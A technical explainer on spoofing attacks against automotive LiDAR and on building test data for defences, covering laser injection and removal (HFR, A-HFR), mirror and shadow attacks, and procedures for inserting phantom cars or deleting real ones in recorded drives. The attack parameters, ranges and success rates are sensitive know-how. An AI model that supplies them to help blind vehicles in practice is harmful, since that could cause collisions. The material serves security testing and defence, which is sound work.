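# Attacks on LiDAR perception and how defences are tested with simulated and real data

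## LiDAR scans, object detectors and three kinds of test data

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A LiDAR on a self-driving car fires pulses in many directions and builds a 3D picture of the street, typically ten or twenty times a second. Software finds the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in that picture, and the vehicle plans its driving around them.

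An attacker can alter a LiDAR scan by changing the light that reaches the sensor. An injection attack adds false points to the scan, usually to make a car appear on an empty road. This nonexistent car is called a phantom. A removal attack suppresses true points so that a real car goes undetected. Security researchers call either attack spoofing when the attacker uses their own signals, usually laser light aimed at the sensor. A roadside mirror can also create a phantom.

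Many groups have proposed defences and tested them with different data, software and scoring methods. A published success rate means little unless the reader knows which ones the group used.

### From laser pulse to point cloud

Most automotive LiDARs work by time of flight. The sensor emits a pulse, waits for the echo and converts the delay Δt into a distance r:

r = cΔt / 2n

Here c is the speed of light and n is the refractive index of air, which is close to 1. The 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back. An echo from a car 20 m away arrives after about 133 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) gives an equation in which the received power falls with the square of the distance, so the sensor receives a quarter as much light from a surface at 40 m as it would from the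 same surface at 20 m. Each echo the sensor reports is called a return and has a direction, a distance and usually a brightness.

In the common spinning design, a column of lasers at fixed vertical angles turns about an upright axis and fires at regular steps of azimuth (horizontal angle). A scan is therefore a table, called a range image, with one row per laser, one column per azimuth step and one ray per cell. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) uses an Ouster sensor with 64 beams and 1,024 steps (65,536 rays) and a Velodyne with 16 beams and 1,800 steps (28,800 rays). *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of LiDAR attacks, uses a grid of 64 by about 2,651, or roughly 170,000 rays, for drives recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. Converting every return from angles and distance into x, y and z coordinates gives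 the point cloud.

The grid limits which false points are realistic. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks, points out that an injected point must lie at one of the sensor's fixed vertical angles, and that a sensor which reports only the strongest echo can record only one point per ray. A test that scatters false points freely through space contains points the sensor could never have reported. A defence might score well by detecting those points but fail against an attack with a real laser.

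A pulse stops at the first opaque surface it meets, so a scan normally records only the nearest surface along each ray, an effect called occlusion. A parked van leaves a wedge of empty space behind it in the scan, and if a car is half behind the van, only the half that sticks out appears. If a ray hits a wall at 15 m, an unattacked scan has no point at 25 m on the same ray. Several defences check for points that break this pattern.

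A laser beam has some width, so it can land partly on one surface and partly on another. Rife and Li tracked single rays across scans from almost stationary sensors. The distance measured by a ray aimed at a flat wall varied with a standard deviation of only 2 cm over 30 scans. A ray aimed at a window measured the distance to the glass in three scans and to the room behind it in the others, and one that passed through a tree gave distances up to 2 m apart. Weather has the same effect on a larger scale. *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (2025) names fog, rain, snow and road spray as the main source of multiple returns, with vegetation, wires and chain-link fences as further causes.

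When a pulse produces several echoes, some sensors report the strongest, some the last, and some more than one. Rife and Li describe the strongest echo as the usual preference for cars. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, which keeps the first two returns of each pulse. A defence that treats every point behind another surface as an attack will raise false alarms at shop windows and hedges, and tests on scenes without either will miss this problem.

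### What the detector has to work with

The detector is the learned model that draws 3D boxes around objects in the point cloud. Each box has a position, size, heading, class (such as "car") and confidence score. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) sort single-scan detectors into bird's-eye-view, voxel-based and point-wise designs. Two other groups of detectors use more data than a single scan.

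- Bird's-eye-view detectors flatten the point cloud into a top-down image and run a 2D image network on it, as Baidu's Apollo 5.0 driving software does.
- Voxel detectors divide space into small blocks (voxels), and pillar detectors divide it into vertical columns; both compute a summary of the points in each cell and search those summaries for objects.
- Point-wise detectors work on the individual points, propose boxes from them and refine the boxes in a second stage.
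- Multi-frame detectors combine the current scan with earlier ones.
- Camera-LiDAR fusion detectors combine the point cloud with camera images, either inside one network or by merging two separate lists of detections.

The groups overlap, since a voxel detector can also use several scans or a camera. Voxels are the most common choice in driving, according to *Semantic-Supervised Spatial-Temporal Fusion for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2025). *FastBEVFusion* (2026) explains that pillars save computing time because they need no 3D convolutions, the slow step in many voxel designs. The design matters in a security test because an attack tuned to one may do nothing to another. Sun, Cao and colleagues built 20 sets of false points that fooled Apollo 5.0, but none worked on a pillar detector or a point-wise detector.

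Whatever the design, the detector often has surprisingly few points to go on. Take the rear face of a car, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, and a sensor with a ray every 0.2 degrees across and every 0.4 degrees up. At 20 m the face spans about 5.16 degrees by 4.30 degrees. That is 25.8 steps across and 10.7 up, or about 277 points. At 40 m both angles halve and the count drops to a quarter, about 69. In general

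N ≈ wh / (r² · Δa · Δe)

where w and h are the width and height of the face, r is its distance, and Δa and Δe are the two angular steps in radians. At 80 m the same car face gets about 17 points. The formula assumes that every ray hits the face squarely and comes back, so dark paint, glass or a partly hidden car will lower the count.

The number of points on an object falls just as steeply with distance in recorded data. In *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, an object has up to 12,000 points at 3 m and up to 100 at 80 m. Detectors have to accept cars with few points, or they would miss distant and half-hidden ones. A few hundred false or missing points can determine whether an object is detected, and sometimes far fewer are enough. Sun, Cao and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which 60 false points made a detector report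 a car close in front of the vehicle, where a real car should give about 2,000.

### The basic scores

Scoring a result requires ground truth, the correct answer to compare it with. For a detector, this is usually a set of true boxes, and the tester has to decide when a predicted box counts as a match.

The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the volume they share divided by the volume they fill together. Suppose a car's true box is 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high, and the predicted box is the same size but 0.5 m too far forward. They share 10.5 cubic metres and together fill 13.5, so the IoU is 0.78. With an error of 1 m, it is 9 / 15 = 0.60. In KITTI, an older driving dataset on which much of the attack research relies, a car detection must have an IoU above 0.7 to count as correct, so only the half-metre error passes. Under the same rule, a phantom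 car that the detector places one metre from the planned spot counts as a failed attack, though the vehicle would probably brake for it anyway.

For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues instead match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight shift can reduce the IoU to zero even though the detector has found the person.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that get a matching box. If a street holds 10 cars and the detector draws 8 boxes, of which 6 match, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. One successful phantom adds a ninth box that matches no real object, so precision falls to 6/9 = 0.67 and recall stays at 0.60. If a removal attack instead hides one of the six detected cars, recall falls to 5/10 = 0.50, while precision falls only to 5/7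 = 0.71.

Both depend on the minimum confidence at which a box counts. Average precision (AP) covers all confidence thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose there are 4 real cars, and the detector's boxes in order of falling confidence are right, right, wrong and right, with the fourth car never found. Precision is 1 when the first and second cars are found and 3/4 when the third is found, and the fourth car adds 0. Each car is a quarter of the recall axis, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over object classes, so an AP of 0.69 for cars and 0.51 for pedestrians gives an mAP of 0.60.

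Datasets calculate mAP differently, so an mAP from one should not be compared with an mAP from another. nuScenes also averages over four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m). *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that nuScenes leaves out any object with no LiDAR or radar return. This is sensible for ordinary driving, but in a removal test, a tester who recounts the returns after the attack could leave out exactly those cars that the attack hid completely.

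Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that cause the detection error the attacker wanted. If 200 phantoms lead to 64 matching boxes, the ASR is 0.32. Zhang and colleagues count an injection as a success when a predicted box overlaps the phantom's intended box with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a removal as a success when no predicted box overlaps the real car's box by that much. ASR can change a lot while mAP barely changes, because one extra box per scan has little effect among the boxes for all the ordinary cars. In their hardest test with a phantom at a fixed place in the street, the attack on the detector CenterPoint had an ASR of 0.32, yet the detector's mAP was 65.2, compared with 65.7 on clean data.

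### Three kinds of test data

Testers need scans that contain attacks, and they can get them in three ways. A modified recording is a real LiDAR recording to which software has added an attack. In a fully simulated scene, software simulates the world, the sensor and the attack. A physical recording comes from a real sensor during a real attack.

ATLAS uses modified recordings of Waymo drives. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) tested *MirrorGuard*, a defence against roadside mirrors that create phantoms, on the other two kinds of data: scenes from the open-source driving simulator CARLA and recordings of a real car passing a real mirror.

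| | Modified recording | Fully simulated scene | Physical recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is real | Street, traffic, sensor and its noise | Nothing, apart from any constants taken from measurements | Street, sensor and attack |
| Ground truth | Hand-made boxes for real objects, plus a record of what the software added or removed | Every object's box and the true origin of every return | Hand labels, often for only some of the scans |
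| What a tester can vary safely | Strength, place and timing of the attack, but not the drive itself | Almost anything: speed, sensor, attack, even crashes | Little: a few set-ups, usually at low speed |
| Example | Zhang and colleagues: over 460,000 scans from 195 drives | Bouferroum and colleagues: 19,168 attack scans | Bouferroum and colleagues: 2,302 scans from 9 drives |

Physical recordings are more realistic than simulated data but harder to label. In the recordings of the mirror attack, phantom and genuine returns lie side by side in the direction of the mirror, and no box separates them. People therefore had to label single returns by hand, and Bouferroum and colleagues scored 224 of the 2,302 scans. The car drove at about 8 km/h past mirrors of three sizes at three tilts. In the CARLA simulator, the source of each return is known, and the same group could raise the speed to 35 km/h,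 vary the number of laser beams from 16 to 128 and let a following car run into the one that braked for a phantom. The last experiment is a closed-loop test, in which the driving software acts on what it perceives and its actions change what it perceives next. A modified recording can't be used for such a test because the software can't change a drive that has already happened.

The computed parts of the test data are only as accurate as the model that produces them. CARLA does not simulate mirror reflections, so Bouferroum and colleagues added the physics themselves and set the phantom's brightness from measurements of real phantoms. Zhang and colleagues took their removal rates from other researchers' hardware experiments, and they leave testing their ranking of detectors with a real spoofing device to future work.

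Tests should also include drives without any attack. These need no labelling because every return is genuine, so anything a defence removes is a mistake. Bouferroum and colleagues used 459 scans of ordinary city driving for this, along with simulated drives that they repeated with the mirror's reflection switched off.

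## What attackers have been shown to do to LiDAR scans

A test of a defence needs an attacker with realistic limits. Software can add any number of false points to a scan and delete any real ones, but a person with a laser has to hit a small sensor on a vehicle's roof, at the right instant, with more light than the true echo carries. Success depends on the sensor, and nearly all the early measurements were made on one model, the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR with 16 lasers. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine LiDARs and found that a central assumption about injection attacks held only for the VLP-16.

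### How laser spoofing works

The attacker fires laser pulses into the LiDAR's receiver. If an attack pulse is stronger than the genuine echo, the sensor records it instead and calculates a distance from its arrival time. A later pulse produces a more distant point, but the attacker can move points only along the sensor's rays. On a sensor that reports one return per ray, each false point replaces any true point on that ray.

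In a synchronised attack, the attacker detects the LiDAR's pulses and uses its known scan pattern to predict when each later ray will fire, which lets them control individual points. An asynchronous attack doesn't require knowledge of the scan pattern and can affect many rays, but the attacker can't choose the distance of each false point.

### From ten false points to a phantom car

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues demonstrated the first spoofing attack in 2015 by relaying a LiDAR's own pulses back to it. Sato and colleagues count at least 200 false points from this attack. The points always lay in the direction of the attacker's device, and they could not appear nearer than the device because a relayed pulse has to travel there and back.

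In 2017, Shin, Kim and colleagues got around the distance limit by synchronising with the sensor and timing their pulses for its later firings. This let them place points nearer to the sensor than their own device, but only about 10 of them, in a single horizontal line. In a removal attack, they also used a strong continuous beam to hide a 41 by 42 cm metal plate for less than four seconds.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether false points could make driving software report an obstacle. Their improved equipment produced about 100 false points on a VLP-16 LiDAR from more than 10 m away. The points covered all 16 vertical angles but only 8 degrees horizontally, and about 60 of them were stable. They ran the laser experiments indoors, so they added the measured points to recorded drives from Sunnyvale,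 California, and ran the modified scans through the Baidu Apollo driving software.

Blind injection did not make Apollo report a false obstacle in any of the group's experiments. The group first replayed attack traces from Shin and colleagues' work and from their own. They then placed their own traces at 100 angles around the vehicle, and finally tried 100 random shapes of 160 points each, 4 to 6 m from the vehicle. A real car at that distance covers a much wider angle and produces far more points than the injected shapes.

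The same group then searched for arrangements of up to 60 points that Apollo would accept as an obstacle about 5 m ahead. They rotated, shifted and stretched their measured traces to keep the results close to what the laser could produce. An ordinary optimiser succeeded in about 30% of cases because it often got stuck at a poor solution. Starting it from many sampled positions raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the phantoms made a moving vehicle brake hard and kept another stationary after it stopped for a red light.

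The 75% figure comes from modified recordings and assumes an attacker with full access to the detector, so it is not a suitable starting point for modelling a less informed attacker.

Later work raised the number of points. Sun and colleagues' software attack and the frustum attack on camera-LiDAR fusion both assumed about 200. Sato and colleagues report that *PLA-LiDAR* (2023), a laser attack that could inject or remove objects, reached about 4,200 points in tests on two LiDARs.

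Attackers may be able to manipulate a LiDAR's output with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser, an approach Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) investigated in *PhantomLiDAR*. The interference acts on modules inside the sensor, including the circuit that receives the laser echoes and the parts that steer the beam. A defence that only checks the timing of incoming light might not protect against this kind of attack.

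### Hiding a real object

LiDARs measure very short distances poorly, so the sensor and the driving software filter out points closer than a set threshold. In *You Can’t See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) used this filter to remove real points from scans. They placed strong false echoes closer than the threshold. The sensor kept each false echo because it was stronger than the true one, and the filter then deleted the false one, leaving no point on that ray.

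The group found that the VLP-16 itself discards points within 40 cm. By default, Apollo discards this sensor's points within 90 cm, and Autoware, an open-source driving system, discards those within 40 cm. The attack worked in all three of the sensor's return modes, including the one that reports two echoes per pulse.

Indoors, with the attacker 2.5 m from the LiDAR, the attack stably removed all points across about 45 degrees. At 80 points per degree, that is about 3,600 points. The width of the hidden region at distance d is

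w = 2d · sin(Δθ/2)

where Δθ is the angular width of the attack. An attack 45 degrees wide hides a strip 7.7 m across at a distance of 10 m. One that is 5 degrees wide hides 1.7 m at 20 m, slightly less than the width of a car.

Cao and colleagues also built a camera-based tracking system and drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone from 5 m away. Their success rate was 92.7% when success meant removing at least 90% of the cone's points, and 83.6% when it meant removing all of them. Anyone comparing removal rates between studies needs to know which threshold each one used.

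A detector can miss an object even when some of the object's points remain. In modified KITTI recordings of 100 cars and 100 pedestrians, Apollo's average confidence for cars fell below its detection threshold once the attack was 15 degrees wide. For PointPillars, a widely used detector, 6 degrees was enough. For pedestrians, the widths were 3 degrees for Apollo and 2 degrees for PointPillars. AVOD, which combines camera and LiDAR data, was also vulnerable, and its detection rate for cars fell from 82% without an attack to 6% at 15 degrees.

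### What changed with newer sensors

Sato and colleagues made three main criticisms of earlier research. Researchers had tested only the VLP-16 and assumed the results would apply to other LiDARs. They had also assumed that an attacker could inject a point pattern designed in advance, such as the rear of a car, without showing that a real laser could do it. Finally, they had chosen the size of the spoofing errors in their software models by intuition.

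The group therefore measured how accurately they could inject a chosen pattern into a VLP-16. Individual points had a random distance error of about 10 cm within a scan, and the whole pattern moved back and forth by about 35 cm between scans. Both are standard deviations, and both errors act along the ray. The group wrote the position of an injected point as

x′ = x + (δ_random + δ_point + δ_scan) · x/|x|

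where x is the intended position measured from the sensor, and x/|x| is the direction of the ray. The tester draws δ_point separately for each point (standard deviation 10 cm) and δ_scan once for the whole pattern (35 cm). The term δ_random is zero for the VLP-16 and accounts for timing randomisation on newer sensors.

With a better-focused beam, the group injected at least 6,131 points indoors and 6,514 outdoors in daylight, at distances up to 10 m. The points spanned 82 to 101 degrees. Imitating a nearby car ahead takes about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so an attacker with this equipment can inject a whole car without exploiting a detector's weakness to sparse patterns. Earlier outdoor measurements on the same sensor had fallen below 1,000 points at 8 m and beyond. Sato and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's beam was spreading out. If so, defences that assume an attacker can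 inject only 200 points, or that attacks fade in daylight, depend on the limits of older equipment.

Newer LiDARs put most of their electronics on a single chip, which allows more complex signal processing. Sato and colleagues call these "new-generation" sensors. Their results table includes two older and five newer models. They could not synchronise with the scan on the newer ones, so they used random high-frequency pulses to inject points.

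They also introduced high-frequency removal (HFR), an attack that needs no synchronisation. The attacker fires pulses more often than the LiDAR does, so an attack pulse reaches the receiver during every measurement. True points move to random distances or disappear. At one million pulses per second, the random distances spread evenly from 0 to 150 m (c/2f, where c is the speed of light and f is the pulse frequency).

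| Sensor | Relevant feature | Points injected | Points removed by HFR | Share removed within the attacked width | Attacked width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | One laser fires at a time | 6,523 | 5,358 | 78.1% | 85.8° |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Two lasers fire together | 9,711 | 8,778 | 72.2% | 76.0° |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 | 28 | 43.8% | 0.72° |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 | 24.8% | 103.4° |
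| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | about 19,200 | 79.9% | 81.7° |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | about 206,000 | 91.3% | 70.0° |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 | 2.1% | 34.2° |

The 19,182 points injected into the Horizon were scattered noise that the attacker could not arrange into a car. The OS1-32 looks almost immune mainly because the group's laser did not match its wavelength. The percentage for the Helios is low because the attack beam did not fill the sensor's very tall field of view. In the middle of that field, where other vehicles appear, the attack removed points about as well as it did on other sensors.

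Attackers face another limit on the VLP-32c, which fires two lasers at once. The attacker's beam reaches both receivers, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. The attacker can inject many points but can't choose each one. This left the VLP-16 as the only one of the seven sensors on which the group could inject a chosen pattern.

Most attack points were also unusually bright. On a scale of 0 to 255, the direct laser light gave values above 200 and the laboratory wall gave values below 70. The group used this difference to count false points. A defence tested only on recordings like these might work by recognising brightness, so it should also be tested on false points of ordinary brightness.

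In an outdoor test, HFR also hid five real parked cars from Apollo's PointPillars detector in all 100 scans taken over 10 seconds. The attack left some random points behind, and Sato and colleagues suggest that a software defence could look for this noise.

### Timing randomisation

Timing randomisation varies the interval between a LiDAR's pulses. Manufacturers added it to reduce interference between LiDARs on different vehicles, but it also stops an attacker from predicting when the next pulse will fire. A wrong guess shifts the false point by 15 cm for every nanosecond of error.

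Sato and colleagues measured the variation in five sensors. The resulting distance errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 m for the Helios, 7.5 m for the L515, 26 m for the Horizon, 33 m for the OS1-32 and 110 m for the Leddar Pixell. They applied these errors to a simulated phantom car in a KITTI scene, at distances from 0 to 14 m. The table gives the injection success rates against PointPillars trained on five datasets.

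| Timing model | KITTI | Lyft | nuScenes | Waymo | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, no randomisation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Helios | 2% | 100% | 100% | 26% | 48% |
| L515 | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Horizon | 39% | 96% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| OS1-32 | 47% | 99% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Pixell | 60% | 96% | 100% | 36% | 1% |

Randomisation greatly reduced injection success for the models trained on KITTI, Waymo and Apollo data. It made little difference on average for the Lyft model and none for the nuScenes model. Those two could detect a car from as few as 10 randomly chosen points, so the attacker hardly needed a recognisable shape. How effective a defence appears could therefore depend heavily on which model is used to test it.

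The KITTI column shows that more randomness did not always mean fewer successes. The scoring rule may be part of the reason. The group counted an injection as successful if any detected box overlapped the planned phantom at all, so a stray box near the right place could count as a success. ATLAS requires an IoU of at least 0.7. A tester who uses the looser rule should also score the same area in the unattacked scan, to see how often a box appears there anyway.

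Timing randomisation gave weaker protection against removal. HFR doesn't depend on predicting the scan, so its pulses still reached the receiver. In the detector tests, the average removal success rate was 35% lower with the Helios model than with the VLP-16. The attack still caused crashes when Sato and colleagues ran Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator, where the vehicle approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the attack began 17 m or more from the car, all 10 trials with the Helios model ended in a collision. Without an attack, the vehicle always stopped in time.

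The group still recommends timing randomisation for future LiDARs because it works against both kinds of synchronised attack without reducing range or eye safety.

### Pulse fingerprinting

A LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting marks its own pulses so that it can reject others. The XT32 appears to send a pair of pulses for each measurement and to accept an echo only if its two pulses are separated by the same gap. Sato and colleagues inferred this from the pulses they recorded, as the manufacturer has not published the details.

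Random attack pulses sometimes matched the gap by chance, letting 113 false points through. That is too few to remove a nearby car but often enough to create a fake one. Cutting a simulated phantom to 100 points reduced injection success by only 3% on average. With the XT32, removal success was 63% lower than with the VLP-16, and none of the 70 simulated drives under attack ended in a collision.

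The difference comes from the detectors. A detector that can recognise a car from a few points will still find a real car after an attacker has removed a small part of it, but it will also detect a fake car made of only a few points. The models trained on Lyft and nuScenes data were vulnerable to injection and resistant to removal, while the opposite was true of those trained on Waymo and Apollo data. This is a good reason to test every defence against both kinds of attack, even if it was designed to stop only one.

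A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. Splitting that power among N pulses shrinks the sensor's range to roughly 1/√N of the original, so four pulses would cut a 120 m range to about 60 m.

The protection against removal did not last long. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented an attack called adaptive HFR (A-HFR), which fires pulses more than 25 times as often as HFR. In an ideal case, the chance that a pulse passes the check is

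p = min(1, T_α / T_A)

where T_α is the timing error that the sensor tolerates and T_A is the interval between attack pulses. Shorter intervals therefore raise the chance of a match. The laser would overheat if it fired this quickly all the time, so A-HFR does so only while the LiDAR is scanning the object that the attacker wants to hide. The attacker needs a rough idea of the scan timing but doesn't have to predict each pulse.

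On three commercial LiDARs, A-HFR removed over 96% of the points within a region 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. At a distance of 20 m, that region is about 7 m wide. A car 1.8 m wide would span its full width only when about 5 m away or closer. A defence that relies on fingerprinting to stop removal attacks now needs testing against both HFR and A-HFR.

### Attacks on moving vehicles

Before 2025, no group had spoofed the LiDAR of a vehicle approaching at more than about 5 km/h, and the longest attack range was 15 m. Sato and colleagues built a roadside system that tracks a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits. It could aim at a vehicle 110 m away that was approaching at 60 km/h.

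At that speed, HFR succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 m away, which the group gives as the braking distance. A-HFR succeeded 100% of the time until the vehicle was 40 m away. A synchronised injection attack, which works only on older sensors, added at least 1,000 points to the scan.

A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h must brake hard to stop within 20 m, with a deceleration of v²/2d, or about 6.9 m/s². At half that deceleration, it would need 40 m. If an obstacle stays hidden until the vehicle is 20 m away, a vehicle that brakes less sharply than 6.9 m/s² will hit it, even if it reacts instantly.

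The group also tested vehicles controlled by Autoware. One failed to detect an SUV-sized mock-up and drove into it. According to their project website, Sato and colleagues ran this removal test at night on a private road with a VLP-32c, an older sensor, and drove at 5 km/h to avoid damage. There is evidence that removal works at 60 km/h, but the crash was shown only at this low speed and with the older sensor. The group also assumed a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to detecting such attacks.

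None of these measurements covers every LiDAR on the road. The 2023 study did not include sensors that use 1,550 nm light or the LiDARs on Waymo's robotaxis, which are not on sale. Testers who add attacks to Waymo recordings are therefore relying on limits to the attacker's abilities that were measured on different hardware.

### Objects, shadows and mirrors

Some attacks change the scene rather than the sensor's signals. An adversarial object is a physical object shaped to confuse a detector. Tu and colleagues (2020) designed one that sits on a car's roof and hides the whole car from the detector. Its points are genuine returns from a real surface, so a defence that looks for false laser pulses would not detect it. Cao and colleagues note that such objects must be built very precisely, which limits their use in practice.

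In Shadow Hack (2025), the attacker places material that the LiDAR measures poorly, such as a mirror sheet, to create a gap in the scan like the shadow behind a real object. The detector may then report an object there. To reproduce this, a tester has to remove the road points in the gap, because adding points alone would not create the gap.

Yahia and colleagues (2025) used roadside mirrors both to inject false points and to remove real ones. A mirror redirects the pulse to another surface and sends the echo back along the same path. The sensor calculates the point's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so the point appears behind the mirror. If the mirror is 8 m away and the reflected wall is 6 m from the mirror, the false point appears 14 m from the sensor in the direction of the mirror. If the mirror points at the sky, there may be no echo, and whatever stands behind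 the mirror is also missing from the scan.

Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting don't stop a mirror attack, because the mirror reflects the LiDAR's own light. The false points move consistently as the vehicle drives past, since they follow the geometry of the reflection. A simulation of the attack has to recalculate that geometry for every scan.

### Attacks on localisation

Vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are, by matching the current scan to a map or to earlier scans. False points can disturb the match and shift the estimated position, even if the detector reports no phantom. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) is an injection attack of this kind. Box-based scores such as ASR and mAP may not reflect this shift, so a test of localisation should measure the error in the vehicle's estimated position and heading.

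### Attacker limits for a test

The limits below come from the two studies by Sato and colleagues. Point counts are for stationary sensors unless the table gives a speed. For a moving vehicle without fingerprinting, a reasonable removal attack starts at 110 m and hides the object until the vehicle is 20 m away. The number of points on a phantom object must also fit the test sensor's grid, since 6,500 points on one LiDAR may cover the same angle as many more on another.

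| Limit | Older sensor (VLP-16) | Newer sensor with timing randomisation | Newer sensor with pulse fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over injected points | Chosen pattern, with errors of 10 cm per point and 35 cm per scan | No chosen pattern; distance errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 m (Helios) to 110 m (Pixell) | Random subset of about 100 points from a chosen pattern |
| Number of injected points | About 6,500 at 10 m; at least 1,000 on an older sensor at 60 km/h | 3,203 (Helios) to 19,182 (Horizon), scattered | 113 (XT32) |
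| Points removed without synchronisation | 78% across 86°, and almost all at the centre | 80% across 82° (Horizon) | 2% across 34° with HFR; over 96% within 20° by 16° with A-HFR |
| Synchronised removal | 97% across 85° | Not possible | Not possible; A-HFR needs only rough timing |

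## Adding attacks to recorded drives

Laser experiments cover a few sensors in a few places. Researchers can test a detector or a defence on hundreds of streets by modifying recorded drives, but the modified recordings are only useful if a real attack could have made the sensor produce the altered scan.

### Inserting a phantom car

The procedure that Zhang and colleagues used for ATLAS is a good template for injection attacks:

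1. Copy the points inside a real car's labelled box from another scan, including their brightness. These points already have the gaps and uneven density of a real measurement.
2. Choose a position and heading for the phantom and set it on the road surface. Zhang and colleagues place it 15 to 20 m ahead and up to 3 m to either side, turn it by up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and adjust the brightness to suit the new distance.
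3. Calculate each point's azimuth, elevation and distance from the sensor, and assign the point to the nearest ray. For Waymo's sensor, this means azimuth steps of 0.1358 degrees and 64 fixed vertical angles.
4. Go through the rays one at a time and decide which returns survive. This step is called ray casting.

A phantom point 17 m ahead of the sensor, 1 m to the left and 1 m below it has a distance of √(17² + 1² + 1²) = 17.1 m, an azimuth of 3.37 degrees and an elevation of −3.36 degrees. It falls in azimuth step 24 (counting from zero), which runs from 3.26 to 3.40 degrees. If the sensor is 2 m above a flat road, the same ray originally hit the road at 34.1 m. The phantom point is nearer, so the software keeps it and deletes the road point. In 1% of such cases, Zhang and colleagues keep the road point as a second return, to imitate a sensor that reports two echoes. If a parked van had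 stopped the ray at 12 m, the software would discard the phantom point. If the ray had passed through the edge of a hedge at 12 m and then reached the road, the software would keep the hedge and phantom points and delete the road point.

Moving a copied car nearer or farther away changes how well its points fit the LiDAR's grid of rays. A car copied from 10 m and placed at 20 m has about four times as many points as there are rays that would hit it, so the tester should keep one point per ray and drop the rest. A car copied from 40 m and placed at 20 m has too few points, so about three quarters of the rays that should hit it pass through and hit the road behind. Defences such as CARLO check for rays that pass through a car in this way.

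Zhang and colleagues' rule for blocked rays treats the phantom as a solid object, so a van in front of it hides it. But on a sensor that reports only the strongest echo, a laser attacker can put a point behind the van by sending a false pulse bright enough to replace the van's echo. To test whether a defence catches such points, testers have to change the rule in step 4 to match the sensor's return mode.

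The procedure also puts every point exactly where the attacker wants it. A tester can add the distance errors measured on the VLP-16 (10 cm per point and 35 cm for the whole pattern) between steps 2 and 3. These errors affect the score as well as the phantom's appearance. If a phantom 4 m long moves 0.7 m along its length and the detector draws a perfect box around it, the IoU with the planned box is 3.3 / 4.7 = 0.70, the threshold for a successful attack. A shift of 0.7 m is two standard deviations of the whole-pattern error, so about one scan in 20 would shift further and fail for this reason alone.

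### Keeping the phantom in place from scan to scan

Many detectors combine several scans, so a phantom has to behave sensibly over time. Zhang and colleagues use two kinds of movement. A vehicle-fixed phantom stays at the same distance and bearing from the victim, as if the attacker were driving alongside. A world-fixed phantom stays at one place in the street while the victim drives towards it, like a parked car. For the world-fixed phantom, the software chooses a position p in one anchor scan and calculates where that place lies in every other scan k:

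p_k = T_k⁻¹ · T_anchor · p

Each T converts the vehicle's coordinates at that moment into fixed world coordinates, using the vehicle's recorded position and heading.

ATLAS alternates 32 clean scans with 32 attacked ones, or about 3.2 seconds of each. It anchors the phantom at the last scan of each attack, 15 to 20 m ahead of the vehicle. If the gap closes at 10 m/s, a phantom that ends 17 m away starts 48 m away. At that distance, the rear of a car can return only about 48 points to a sensor with ray spacings of 0.2 by 0.4 degrees. A tester who moves a 500-point phantom that far away therefore has to thin it to match its distance in each scan.

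### Deleting a real car

A removal attack needs a target, a sector of the scan and a removal rate. Zhang and colleagues pick a labelled car and follow it from scan to scan by predicting its next position from its speed. They then select every point i whose azimuth θ and elevation φ are close enough to those of the car's centre, θ* and φ*:

|θ_i − θ*| ≤ α/2 and |φ_i − φ*| ≤ β/2

The sector is always 16 degrees high (β) and between 10 and 60 degrees wide (α). The software deletes each point inside the sector with a probability taken from Sato and colleagues' measurements of A-HFR. That probability is 97% for a width of 10 degrees, 100% for 20, 99% for 30, 98% for 40, and 90% for 50 and 60.

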